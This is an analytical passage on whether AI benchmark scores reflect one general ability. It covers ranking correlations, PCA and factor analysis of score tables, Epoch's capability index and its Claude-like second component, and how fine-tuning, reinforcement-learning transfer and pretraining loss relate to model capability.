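Range restriction explains part of the disagreement. In Qin and colleagues' data, most scores on the knowledge and mathematics tests lie between 80% and 90%, while scores on SWE-bench Verified run from about 20% to over 60%. The knowledge and mathematics tests had become too easy to separate the models, so small chance differences could decide how the models ranked. With twelve models at most, and fewer where developers had not published a score, even a clearly negative correlation may be due to chance.

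Qin and colleagues also took the two sets of scores from different versions of each model. The general scores come from base models, which have had only the first and longest stage of training, while the agent scores come from the finished models, after further training to follow instructions and use tools. Labs differ in how much of that later training they aim at agent work, which can change how the models rank. The negative correlations are therefore weak evidence about whether a finished model's lead on one test predicts its lead on another.

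How well scores on one test predict scores on another also depends on what the tests cover. When Qin and colleagues turned records of successful agent work into multiple-choice and completion questions, base models' scores on those questions correlated strongly with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. That comparison leaves out several of the twelve models because their base versions are not public. Similarly, SpatialWorld's ranking agreed more with AgentVQA's Spatial Planning domain than with its other domains.

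PACE has the opposite bias from APTBench, because its questions were chosen to predict the agent test. Its 0.81 average is therefore closer to what one could extract from many general tests than to what any single test would show. The extraction method also makes a large difference. Lasso, a common regression technique that picks its own questions, matched the 14 models' agent scores almost perfectly when fitted to all of them, but its average rank correlation was 0.46 when it had to predict a model left out of the fit.

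The questions PACE picked don't have to resemble the work they predict. Of the 100 it picked for SWE-bench Verified, which consists of text and code, 63 came from tests of visual puzzles and web page screenshots. Song and colleagues suggest that those questions separate leading models especially well, whereas most of the models could already handle the coding questions. But with so many questions and so few models, some questions will match the agent ranking by luck, and Song and colleagues warn against reading much into the weight of any single question.

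SWE-bench Verified had both the smallest prediction error of the four agent benchmarks, 2.1 points, and the lowest rank correlation, 0.67. This can happen when the models' scores are close together, since a two-point error is then enough to swap their order, so even accurate score predictions can get the leader wrong.

Benchmarks sometimes rank models differently for reasons unrelated to ability. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared ten models on two cybersecurity benchmarks that both ask models to rate the severity of software vulnerabilities and to identify who carried out an attack. Kendall's correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.29 for severity ratings and 0.24 for identifying attackers, so only about 63% of pairs of models were in the same order on both. The benchmarks use different rules to extract answers from the models' replies, treat alternative names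 for attackers differently, and score the results differently. When a gap between two models appears on one benchmark but not on another, the grading on either one may be the reason.

### Evidence from current models

The order of models can depend on which part of their work a tester grades. *AgentLens* grades coding agents on the whole session as well as the result. Across 15 systems, the Pearson correlation between avoiding common failures and being pleasant to work with was 0.96. Language models judged both, which may partly explain the close agreement. The correlation between passing automatic checks and using tools well was only 0.40. With so few systems, the 95% interval runs from about -0.14 to 0.76, which includes both zero and Epoch's median correlation.

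Even within one benchmark, AgentVQA, the leader changes from domain to domain. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best average, 58.5%, and led in Games, Spatial Planning and Robotics. GPT-5.6 Sol beat it on Web Agents, 47% to 40.5%, and Qwen3.7 Flash led on Egocentric Videos. With 200 questions in each domain, a lead of six or seven points could be luck, but some differences are too large to be luck. Kimi K3 beat Claude Sonnet 5 by 17 points on Egocentric Videos and trailed it by 16 on Web Agents.

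A large lead on one benchmark can also vanish on another when the models come from different labs. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) collected scores on SWE-bench and GPQA for 39 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 led DeepSeek-R1 by almost 29 points on SWE-bench, 73.3% to 44.6%, but the two were about level on GPQA, with Haiku at 71.0% and R1 at 71.5%.

Price and popularity are less reliable than a relevant test for predicting which model will do better. *RehearsalBench* identified the better forecaster of real company changes in 89% of model pairs. Choosing the more expensive model was right in 67% of pairs, and choosing the one ranked higher on LMArena was right in 60%, which matches the odds for similar models in the illustration.

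Benchmarks may also agree with one another more than with people's experience of using an agent. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, studied about 15,000 people who used OpenHands for their own programming. Users could rate the agent's work with up to five stars. They rated only about 5% of interactions, so Chen and colleagues trained a model to estimate the missing ratings and used the real ones to correct its errors.

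GPT-5 outperformed Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven corresponding kinds of task. Both models ran in the same scaffold, so the scaffold does not explain the users' preference. However, ratings reflect more than whether the code works, and the people who give them may not be typical. Ratings also describe sessions in which a person can correct the agent, whereas in most benchmarks the agent works alone.

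## Is there one general ability behind the scores?

If benchmarks rank models in roughly the same order, one number per model might reproduce most of the scores. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general factor explained this. Researchers now look for such a factor in AI models with principal component analysis and factor analysis. Both methods also show what a single number leaves out, which matters most when two leading models have similar general ability.

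### From a table of scores to its dimensions

Take eight invented models and four benchmarks, two in coding and two in mathematics:

| Model | Coding 1 | Coding 2 | Maths 1 | Maths 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | 83 | 75 | 69 | 80 |
| 2 | 77 | 67 | 91 | 85 | 80 |
| 3 | 61 | 75 | 51 | 53 | 60 |
| 4 | 45 | 59 | 67 | 69 | 60 |
| 5 | 47 | 49 | 25 | 39 | 40 |
| 6 | 31 | 33 | 41 | 55 | 40 |
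| 7 | 31 | 25 | 17 | 7 | 20 |
| 8 | 15 | 9 | 33 | 23 | 20 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) first rescales each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then uses the correlations between columns. Here the two coding tests correlate at 0.93, and so do the two mathematics tests. Each coding test correlates with one mathematics test at 0.76 and with the other at 0.73.

The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model when the squared weights add up to 1. In this table all four weights are 0.5, so the component ranks models by their average score. Its variance, called its eigenvalue, is 1 + 0.93 + 0.76 + 0.73 = 3.42, which is 85% of the four columns' total variance of 4.

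The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. Its weights are 0.5 for each coding test and -0.5 for each mathematics test. Its eigenvalue is 1 + 0.93 - 0.76 - 0.73, which is 0.44 before rounding, or 11% of the total. This component describes a model's profile, the pattern of strengths and weaknesses that remains once its general level is removed. Models 1 and 2 both average 80, but Model 1 scores 16 points higher on each coding test and 16 points lower on each mathematics test.

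If every pair of K benchmarks had the same correlation r, the first principal component's share of the variance would be (1 + (K - 1)r) / K. Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73 across 15 benchmarks would give about 75%. A large first component therefore follows from the correlations between benchmarks, and adds no independent evidence that a lead will carry over from one benchmark to another.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, explain how factor analysis differs. PCA summarises all the variance, including whatever is peculiar to one test, while factor analysis models only the variance that tests share. With one factor, the model is

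standardised score = loading × general factor + part specific to the test

A test's loading measures how strongly the factor affects it, and the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. If all four invented tests had a loading of 0.90, every pair would have a correlation of 0.81. The actual correlations are higher within a subject and lower across subjects, so there may be a second factor.

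An analyst who uses two factors can describe the same data either as a general ability plus a relative strength in coding or mathematics, or as separate coding and mathematical abilities that are strongly correlated. Both descriptions fit equally well, so the data alone cannot establish which, if either, corresponds to anything inside the models.

### Deciding how many dimensions are real

Even a table of random numbers has a largest component, so parallel analysis checks whether the observed components are larger than chance would produce. The analyst shuffles each column separately, which breaks any link between a model's scores, and recalculates the eigenvalues. After thousands of shuffles, the analyst keeps a component only if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile for the same component in the shuffled tables.

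In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) did this 10,000 times for a real table of eight models and four benchmarks, which gave thresholds of 2.44 for the first component and 1.48 for the second. By that standard the invented table has only one real dimension, since its first component (3.42) is above the threshold and its second (0.44) is below.

Yet the table does have a second dimension. In each pair of models with the same average, one is 16 points better on both coding tests and the other is 16 points better on both mathematics tests. The first component leaves a variance of only 0.58 for the other three together, so the second could not have reached 1.48. Shuffled tables have no general factor, so they leave far more variance for later components. When a general factor is very strong, this common form of parallel analysis can therefore miss a real profile.

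### How Epoch fits the ECI

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes one dimension from the start. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method with this formula:

expected score = sigmoid(slope × (capability - difficulty))

Ho and colleagues gave each model one capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. They predicted scores from these numbers using the S-shaped curve of item response theory, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Their data had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimize the squared prediction errors, with a small penalty on large values.

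Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' results link their benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. It has no natural unit either, so Ho and colleagues set the zero and the unit by fixing the difficulty and slope of one benchmark, WinoGrande.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version of the ECI, which keeps the formula but estimates a range of plausible values for each model's capability. This version sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports ECI values for 264 models. If a model has scores at several levels of reasoning effort, Epoch uses the best one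 on each benchmark.

The slope determines how large a lead in general capability looks on a particular benchmark. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4. Their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Epoch AI gives these expected scores:

| Benchmark | Model at ECI 140 | Model at ECI 150 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 39% | 59% | 20 points |
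| ARC-AGI | 25% | 72% | 47 points |

The earlier gap between lab A's 60% and lab B's 35% was about 1.02 logits. If it came entirely from general capability, the two agents would differ by about 5 ECI points if the benchmark were as steep as ARC-AGI, or about 13 if it were as shallow as WeirdML.

One number per model predicts scores fairly well. In the original fit, it accounted for an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. But some errors differed by lab. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and often worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did the opposite. Ho and colleagues took this as weak evidence that the two labs had concentrated on different abilities.

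### Epoch's second, Claude-like component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies PCA to the data behind the ECI. The analysis covers benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. Where a model had scores at several reasoning settings, Epoch used the highest. Epoch converted the scores to log-odds. Because PCA requires a complete table, it also filled in (imputed) each missing score from the five most similar models, giving closer models more weight.

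The first component captured about half the variance. Twelve benchmarks make up 80% of its total weight, and all of them have positive weights, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics). A model that scores high on this component tends to do well across the benchmarks.

In Epoch's parallel analysis, the second component was borderline and the rest were small enough to be noise. These benchmarks account for over 80% of the second component's weight:

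| Benchmark | Kind of work | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Tasks in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a computer's graphical interface | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer's graphical interface | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | -0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical events from pictures | -0.28 |
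| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | -0.26 |

A model with a high position on this component is stronger at agent work, and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, than its general level suggests. The five highest were all Claude models, from the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were all OpenAI models. They included both GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are far apart in general capability, so the component does not simply sort strong models from weak ones.

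Epoch AI now measures profiles more directly, using a method described in *Domain-specific ECI*. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimates models' capabilities from one domain's benchmarks alone. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. The difference probably understates how unusual the model is, because its mathematics scores also count towards its general ECI.

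On this measure, Claude models in most generations have been above their general level in software engineering and below it in mathematics, according to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026). But the gap in mathematics was smaller for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, whose mathematics ECIs were within one point of their general ECIs. Labs can change their models' relative strengths from one generation to the next, so a component found in models from 2024 and 2025 may not apply to later ones.

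### What other studies found

Most other studies also find one dominant dimension. Ilić and Gignac (2024) did an early large study of 591 models on 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes a factor analysis of 156 models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used only model configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks, and counted different reasoning settings of one model separately. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) allows for more dimensions, and Maimon and colleagues found the most.

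| Study | Data | Share of variance in first dimension | Dimensions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 66% | A general factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 tasks | Not stated | 8 |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 on, gaps filled | About 50% | 1, with a borderline second |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% | 1 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | 1 |
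| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | A collection named WILD | Almost 70% | Up to 3 |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | 79% | 1 |

The shares are only roughly comparable, because they depend on which benchmarks and models a study includes. Zhu and the 156-model analysis also both use scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, so their results are not independent evidence.

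Maimon and colleagues found eight dimensions partly because of the rule they used to count them. They kept factors with eigenvalues above 1 and aimed to cover 85% of the variance, rather than using parallel analysis. With 44 tasks, a factor with an eigenvalue of 1 explains only 2.3% of the total variance. They describe their eight skills, such as understanding long documents and graduate-level reasoning, as a useful level of detail and do not claim that eight is the one correct number. Even so, two of the models they studied had clearly different skill profiles despite almost the same rating from human voters (1322 and 1316).

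*AI Cartography* also compared six possible structures for the results on the Open LLM Leaderboard's six benchmarks. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark best predicted answers left out of the fit. This structure gave a correct answer a higher probability of being correct than a wrong one 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a general factor alone. Six unrelated abilities with no general factor also reached 95%, but fitted the correlations between answers worse than any other structure. The best structure has the same form as the sum at the start, with a model term and a model-by-benchmark term.

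Researchers have also extended the ECI to four abilities: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older kinds of question answering. They added groups of people as test-takers, and only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score. At first, repeated fits produced different sets of abilities. The results became consistent only after the researchers assumed an order among the human groups and expected each new release in a model family to improve. The four abilities predicted scores left out of the fit better than one did, but their exact form depends partly on these assumptions.

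### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked in early 2024 and has since declined as labs specialised. The full data cover 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the scores are missing, so the main analysis uses five benchmarks with complete results for 19 models. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. Later models could be analysed on only four benchmarks, where the first component accounted for 64% of the variance among four models.

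Groups of four and seven models are too small to establish a decline. Krakauer calls the evidence for a second dimension in the latest group only descriptive, and parallel analysis did not retain a second component in any group large enough to test. The second group also covers only six months, compared with thirteen for the first, and its average score was 80%, compared with 59%. Range restriction could therefore explain the drop even if labs have not specialised.

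Krakauer also removed the first component and found that seven of the ten correlations between what remained of the five benchmarks' scores were negative, with an average of -0.24. Krakauer interprets this as models gaining one ability partly at the expense of another, but the negative average is not evidence of a trade-off. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so after its removal each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. Any five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly -0.25.

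Some pairs of benchmarks were exceptions to that average. After the first component was removed, results on MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.59, and results on GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming problems) correlated at 0.53. These figures are uncertain because they come from only 19 models, but they suggest that among models with the same general level, some are consistently better at hard reasoning and others at routine problem-solving.

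### Could the general factor be an artefact?

Factor analysis treats each model as a separate subject, but Hardy and colleagues point out that many leaderboard entries are retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, so thousands of entries provide much less independent evidence than thousands of unrelated models would. Zhu tested part of this problem by keeping only one configuration of each model. The first factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common rose from 74.5% to 90.2%, so duplicate configurations don't explain why that share is large.

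That test still includes successive releases from the same lab, which are also related to each other. This is a more serious problem for Epoch's second component, which has five Claude models at one end and five OpenAI models at the other. Those ten models are closer to one comparison between two labs than to ten independent observations.

Imputation could also inflate the general factor. A score filled in from similar models reflects little of what is distinctive about the model missing it, so imputation tends to emphasize overall ability and obscure each model's particular strengths and weaknesses. But Zhu and Krakauer imputed no scores in their main analyses and still found one dominant dimension, and the ECI itself uses only scores that exist. Leaving out rows with missing scores makes the sample smaller and more selective. Only 96 of Zhu's 421 configurations had all twelve scores, mainly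 because three of the benchmarks closest to real work covered few models.

The objection about size and release date is stronger. Larger and newer models tend to do better on everything, so a table that mixes old and new models will show a general factor even if scores on different tasks are uncorrelated among models of the same size and age. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in Open LLM Leaderboard results appeared to be a proxy for model size. Kearns proposed a statistical model in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores. It fitted better than ordinary factor analysis and did not require the dominant factor.

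Size explained only part of the agreement. According to Zhu, Kearns's average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 once the effect of size was removed. Leading labs seldom publish the size of their models, so Zhu removed the effect of release date instead. Release date accounted for about half the variance in the first factor. Removing it cut that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the 95% interval for the drop ran from -5 to 33 points. Krakauer's first component fell from 90% to 77% after the same kind of adjustment, and all the correlations between benchmarks stayed positive.

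The adjusted figures are more relevant when comparing two leading models released at about the same time. They show a general factor among contemporaries, though a weaker one than in the raw figures. They don't establish whether this factor reflects a shared ability or labs training for everything at once.

Finally, a general factor in question-and-answer tests may not extend to agents. There are no agent benchmarks in Krakauer's main analysis, the Open LLM Leaderboard, or Maimon and colleagues' 44 tasks. The ECI now includes several, such as OSWorld and PostTrainBench (where agents train language models). But many of its scores come from outside leaderboards that generally don't run every model in the same scaffold, so a good scaffold can make a lab's model appear to have a particular strength in agent work.

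Zhu's data avoid that problem because Artificial Analysis runs every model in one scaffold. They include command-line tasks, simulated customer service and GDPval, a set of paid professional tasks. These benchmarks correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another, and parallel analysis kept one factor for all twelve. When Zhu removed the effect of release date and extracted three factors anyway, the agent work did separate. The table shows seven of the twelve benchmarks:

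| Benchmark | Kind of work | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | Work in a command line | 1.01 | -0.12 | 0.03 |
| GDPval | Paid professional tasks | 0.84 | 0.13 | -0.04 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Work in a command line | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| τ³-Banking | Customer service for a bank | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
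| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| CritPt | Research physics problems | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

Loadings can exceed 1 because the factors are correlated. The third factor correlates at 0.67 with the first and 0.72 with the second, so models that are strong in one of the three abilities still tend to be strong in the others. The loadings are imprecise, and Zhu treats them as exploratory. Still, the division between agent work and hard reasoning resembles Epoch's second component, and differences between scaffolds cannot have produced it in Zhu's data. None of the twelve benchmarks is a research project lasting many hours, so the result may not hold for the longest research-style tasks.

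### Two models at the same general level

Zhu's second test shows how far the scores of two models with the same general level differ in practice. It used each configuration's average on eleven benchmarks to predict its score on the other four, which were the closest to real work. The average accounted for 77% of the variance, and the typical error was 0.474 standard deviations. If a general factor alone determined scores, that error would come only from luck.

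If two models have the same average score and independent errors, the gap between them on a given benchmark has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.474, or 0.67, measured in standard deviations of scores across models. Assuming normal distributions, about 14% of such pairs would be more than one standard deviation of scores apart, compared with 48% of pairs chosen at random, and only about 0.3% would be more than two apart. A moderate gap between two equally capable models is therefore unremarkable, but a very large one is hard to explain by chance.

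Zhu then replaced the average with three factors, which can also represent a model's profile. This cut the squared error by about a sixth under the best-fitting method. Two other methods fitted less well and did worse with the factors than with the average, so even that gain is uncertain. Most of what the average misses therefore appears to be luck or specific to a single benchmark, and a broad strength such as agent work explains only a small part. A lead that comes from a broad strength should carry over to similar work, as Model 1's does across both invented coding tests, but a lead specific to one benchmark should not.

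The ECI gives a rough estimate of how much of a gap general capability can explain. Near the middle of the scale, a one-point lead in ECI corresponds to a lead of about 5 percentage points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and 2 on one as shallow as WeirdML. If lab A's and lab B's models were one ECI point apart, that difference would explain at most about 5 of the 25 points between their agents on a benchmark no steeper than ARC-AGI. At least about 20 points would have to come from the models' profiles, the scaffolds, the test setup or luck.

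## Do abilities rise together by nature or because labs train them all?

A single dimension can summarise most benchmark scores, but that doesn't explain why models' abilities rise together. The reason matters when comparing two labs, because it determines whether the training that raised one score also raised others. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a lab can only improve its model by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models can have many separate abilities, and a lab has to do unrelated work to improve each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, and labs pay to improve all the abilities.

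Abilities have developed separately in some AI systems and together in others. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Later, language models trained only to predict the next word of web text outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks. Epoch leans towards the view that abilities rise together because labs train them all, partly because of the Claude-like component in its data, but it doesn't consider that component strong evidence.

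### What each explanation predicts about a lead

Suppose luck and scaffolds played no part in lab A's 25-point lead. In the deep world, the lead then reflects a difference in underlying ability, so A's model should lead on everything else too. If the benchmark is as steep as ARC-AGI, that difference is about 5 ECI points, which should give A a lead of about 10 percentage points on a benchmark as shallow as WeirdML.

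If abilities rise together only because labs train them all, lab A's lead over lab B on one task shows only that A has done more or better work on that kind of task. The gaps on other tasks depend on the two labs' resources and priorities. If both labs have the same budget, divide it among six kinds of work, and get the same number of points for each dollar, the gaps across the six must add up to zero. A 25-point lead on one would then mean an average deficit of 5 points on the other five. If A has much more to spend than B, it could lead on all six.

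Correlations between benchmarks can't show which explanation is right. Epoch's median correlation of 0.73 suggests that a common factor accounts for most of the variance in scores, but both explanations predict that. If abilities rise together by nature (the deep world), the common factor is the underlying ability. If they rise together because labs train them all (the contingent world), it is the money, computing power and time a lab had for training, and the part specific to each test reflects the lab's priorities. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to change how models are trained and see which scores move.

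### Giving every model the same preparation

A model can lead on a test because it was trained on more material like the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argued that this may explain why one family of models seems better than another. They proposed training every model a little further on the same task data (fine-tuning) before comparing them.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied this idea to 61 models from six families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They used 24 benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, on subjects such as everyday reasoning, science, mathematics and medicine. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned every model on the same examples at three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions, which gave 1,464 fine-tuned models. The table shows the average Kendall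 correlation between different benchmarks' rankings of the models, first without fine-tuning and then with it.

| Benchmarks compared | Models as released | After the same training |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) with every other benchmark | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Language understanding with physics, biology and chemistry | 0.33 | 0.71 |

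After fine-tuning, agreement on how to rank the models rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. If there are no ties, two benchmarks overall put 88% of model pairs in the same order, up from 76%. The first principal component then accounted for 86% of the variance in scores. Among models that had only been pretrained (the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text), those that predicted text better before fine-tuning also tended to score higher after it.

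These results favour the deep explanation, since one dimension accounts for most of the differences that remain between models after all have had the same preparation. But that dimension may largely be size. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and larger models tend to do better on everything. Size cannot by itself explain why agreement rose, because the same models appear in both columns, but it may explain why agreement is as high as 0.76. Agreement across benchmarks would probably be lower for two leading labs' models.

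The same results show how much preparation matters when people use models as released. A customer choosing between Claude and GPT gets whatever preparation each lab provided, so the 0.52 is more relevant to them. The 0.76 is more relevant to a company that plans to fine-tune the model it chooses.

Giving models equal preparation is harder for reasoning tasks, because the result depends on which training examples are used. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples at a time, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16% depending on the source of the examples. They developed a method that needs no training set. It first trains a model on one question with a known answer, to teach it the format. It then trains the model on the benchmark's own questions, rewarding it for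 matching the answer it gives most often.

Wang and Heckel used the method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and several versions that other researchers had trained further for reasoning. In published results, the further-trained versions outperformed the original by 27% on average. This advantage almost disappeared after every model had practised in the same way. Models that practised on half of a test's questions did about equally well on the other half, so they had not simply adapted to particular questions.

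One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the output of a much stronger model and kept its advantage. Later training can therefore add lasting ability, but it can also produce a large lead that a competitor could erase with a little training on the same kind of task.

### Does training in one domain help in others?

Labs now do much of their later training with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its successful behaviour more likely. RL in one domain would improve performance in every domain if abilities rose together entirely by nature, but only in that domain if they rose together entirely because labs train them all.

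*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that gains from RL transferred weakly to other domains. The study compared 18 openly available RL-trained models with their pre-RL versions. The 16 benchmarks covered mathematics, coding, and knowledge-heavy subjects such as law, medicine and finance. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87% in the domains the RL covered and fell by 3.19% in the others.

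These averages depend heavily on one model, Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-7B, which gained 30.12% in its own domain and lost 23.31% elsewhere. If each model counts equally, the other 17 gained an average of about 1.3% in their own domains and lost about 2.0% outside them. DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview is a more typical case of partial transfer. It was trained only on mathematics and gained 5.1% there and 1.7% in other domains.

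The 18 models differ in many ways besides the domain of their training, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of one small model with the same settings, one on mathematics, one on coding and one on knowledge-heavy subjects, using 40,000 problems for each. Training on mathematics helped with coding and vice versa, but neither helped with the knowledge-heavy subjects. Training on the knowledge-heavy subjects helped with mathematics and coding, but gains in one such subject didn't reliably extend to another.

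The strongest transfer appears in *REASONING GYM* (2025), which trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model only on games. The model's results improved by 21.8% on algebra and 13.1% on tasks labelled cognition, although it did poorly at the games. A rise in one general ability should have shown up in the games as well. *REASONING GYM* suggests instead that the model learned to satisfy several constraints at once, which algebra also requires.

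For agents, the most relevant experiment is *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025). A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to run code while solving mathematics problems. It also did better on physics, biology, business and philosophy questions, and in all of them it took more turns and wrote less text. The paper attributes this to tool-use habits that don't depend on the subject. If such habits account for lab A's lead, the lead should extend to other work that uses similar tools, even in an unfamiliar field.

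Other experiments gave conflicting results for the same pairs of domains. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), RL on mathematics made models better at puzzles but often worse at coding. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), RL on mathematics improved coding slightly and made larger models worse at logic puzzles. The direction of transfer therefore depends on the model and the training data, and no single figure for transfer applies to all labs.

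Pretraining may explain some of this variation. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that mathematics, coding and science benefited most from RL in other domains, while logic, simulation and work with tables improved mainly when models were trained on them directly. It attributes this to pretraining data, which contains a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so RL in any domain can draw out knowledge the model already has. If so, abilities in the kinds of work common in pretraining data would tend to rise together even if labs didn't train each one, while abilities in rarer kinds would improve mainly when labs trained them directly.

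If lab A's whole 25-point lead on one research task came from RL on that kind of task, and a third of the gain carried over to other work, as with DeepScaleR, lab A would lead on that other work by roughly 8 points, ignoring any training lab B had done. The share that carries over could be near zero or well above a third. These experiments also used small models and a few kinds of training tasks, whereas leading labs train much larger models on many kinds of work at once.

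### The same pretraining, a different capability

Anthropic's own data show how much training after pretraining can improve a large model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the company's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text before RL begins, so lower is better. The table below combines loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Its figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's charts.

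| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) gives the same index scores, with those for the Claude models in whole numbers. Faisal also notes that each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Losses can therefore be compared only within a lab.

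Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.5 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with about the same loss, and o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one, and that large-scale RL accounts for big gains that loss does not reflect.

Those gains are large compared with the current gap between the leading labs. On the same index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4, a difference of 3 points. That may overstate Claude's lead, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's in public ones. Differences in later training could easily produce or reverse a lead of that size.

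Recent Claude models show the same loose connection between loss and capability. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, loss fell by 0.002 and the index rose by 4.7 points. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, loss fell by 0.011, more than five times as much, but the index rose by about the same amount, 4.8 points. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's ECI scores have not accelerated to the same degree, according to 机器之心.

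The index combines many benchmarks, so none of this settles whether abilities rise together by nature or because labs train them all. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's higher score could mean that RL in a few domains helped in every domain, or that Anthropic used RL in most of the domains the index covers. The figures do count against a simple version of the first explanation, in which pretraining fixes a model's general ability and later training only makes it usable.

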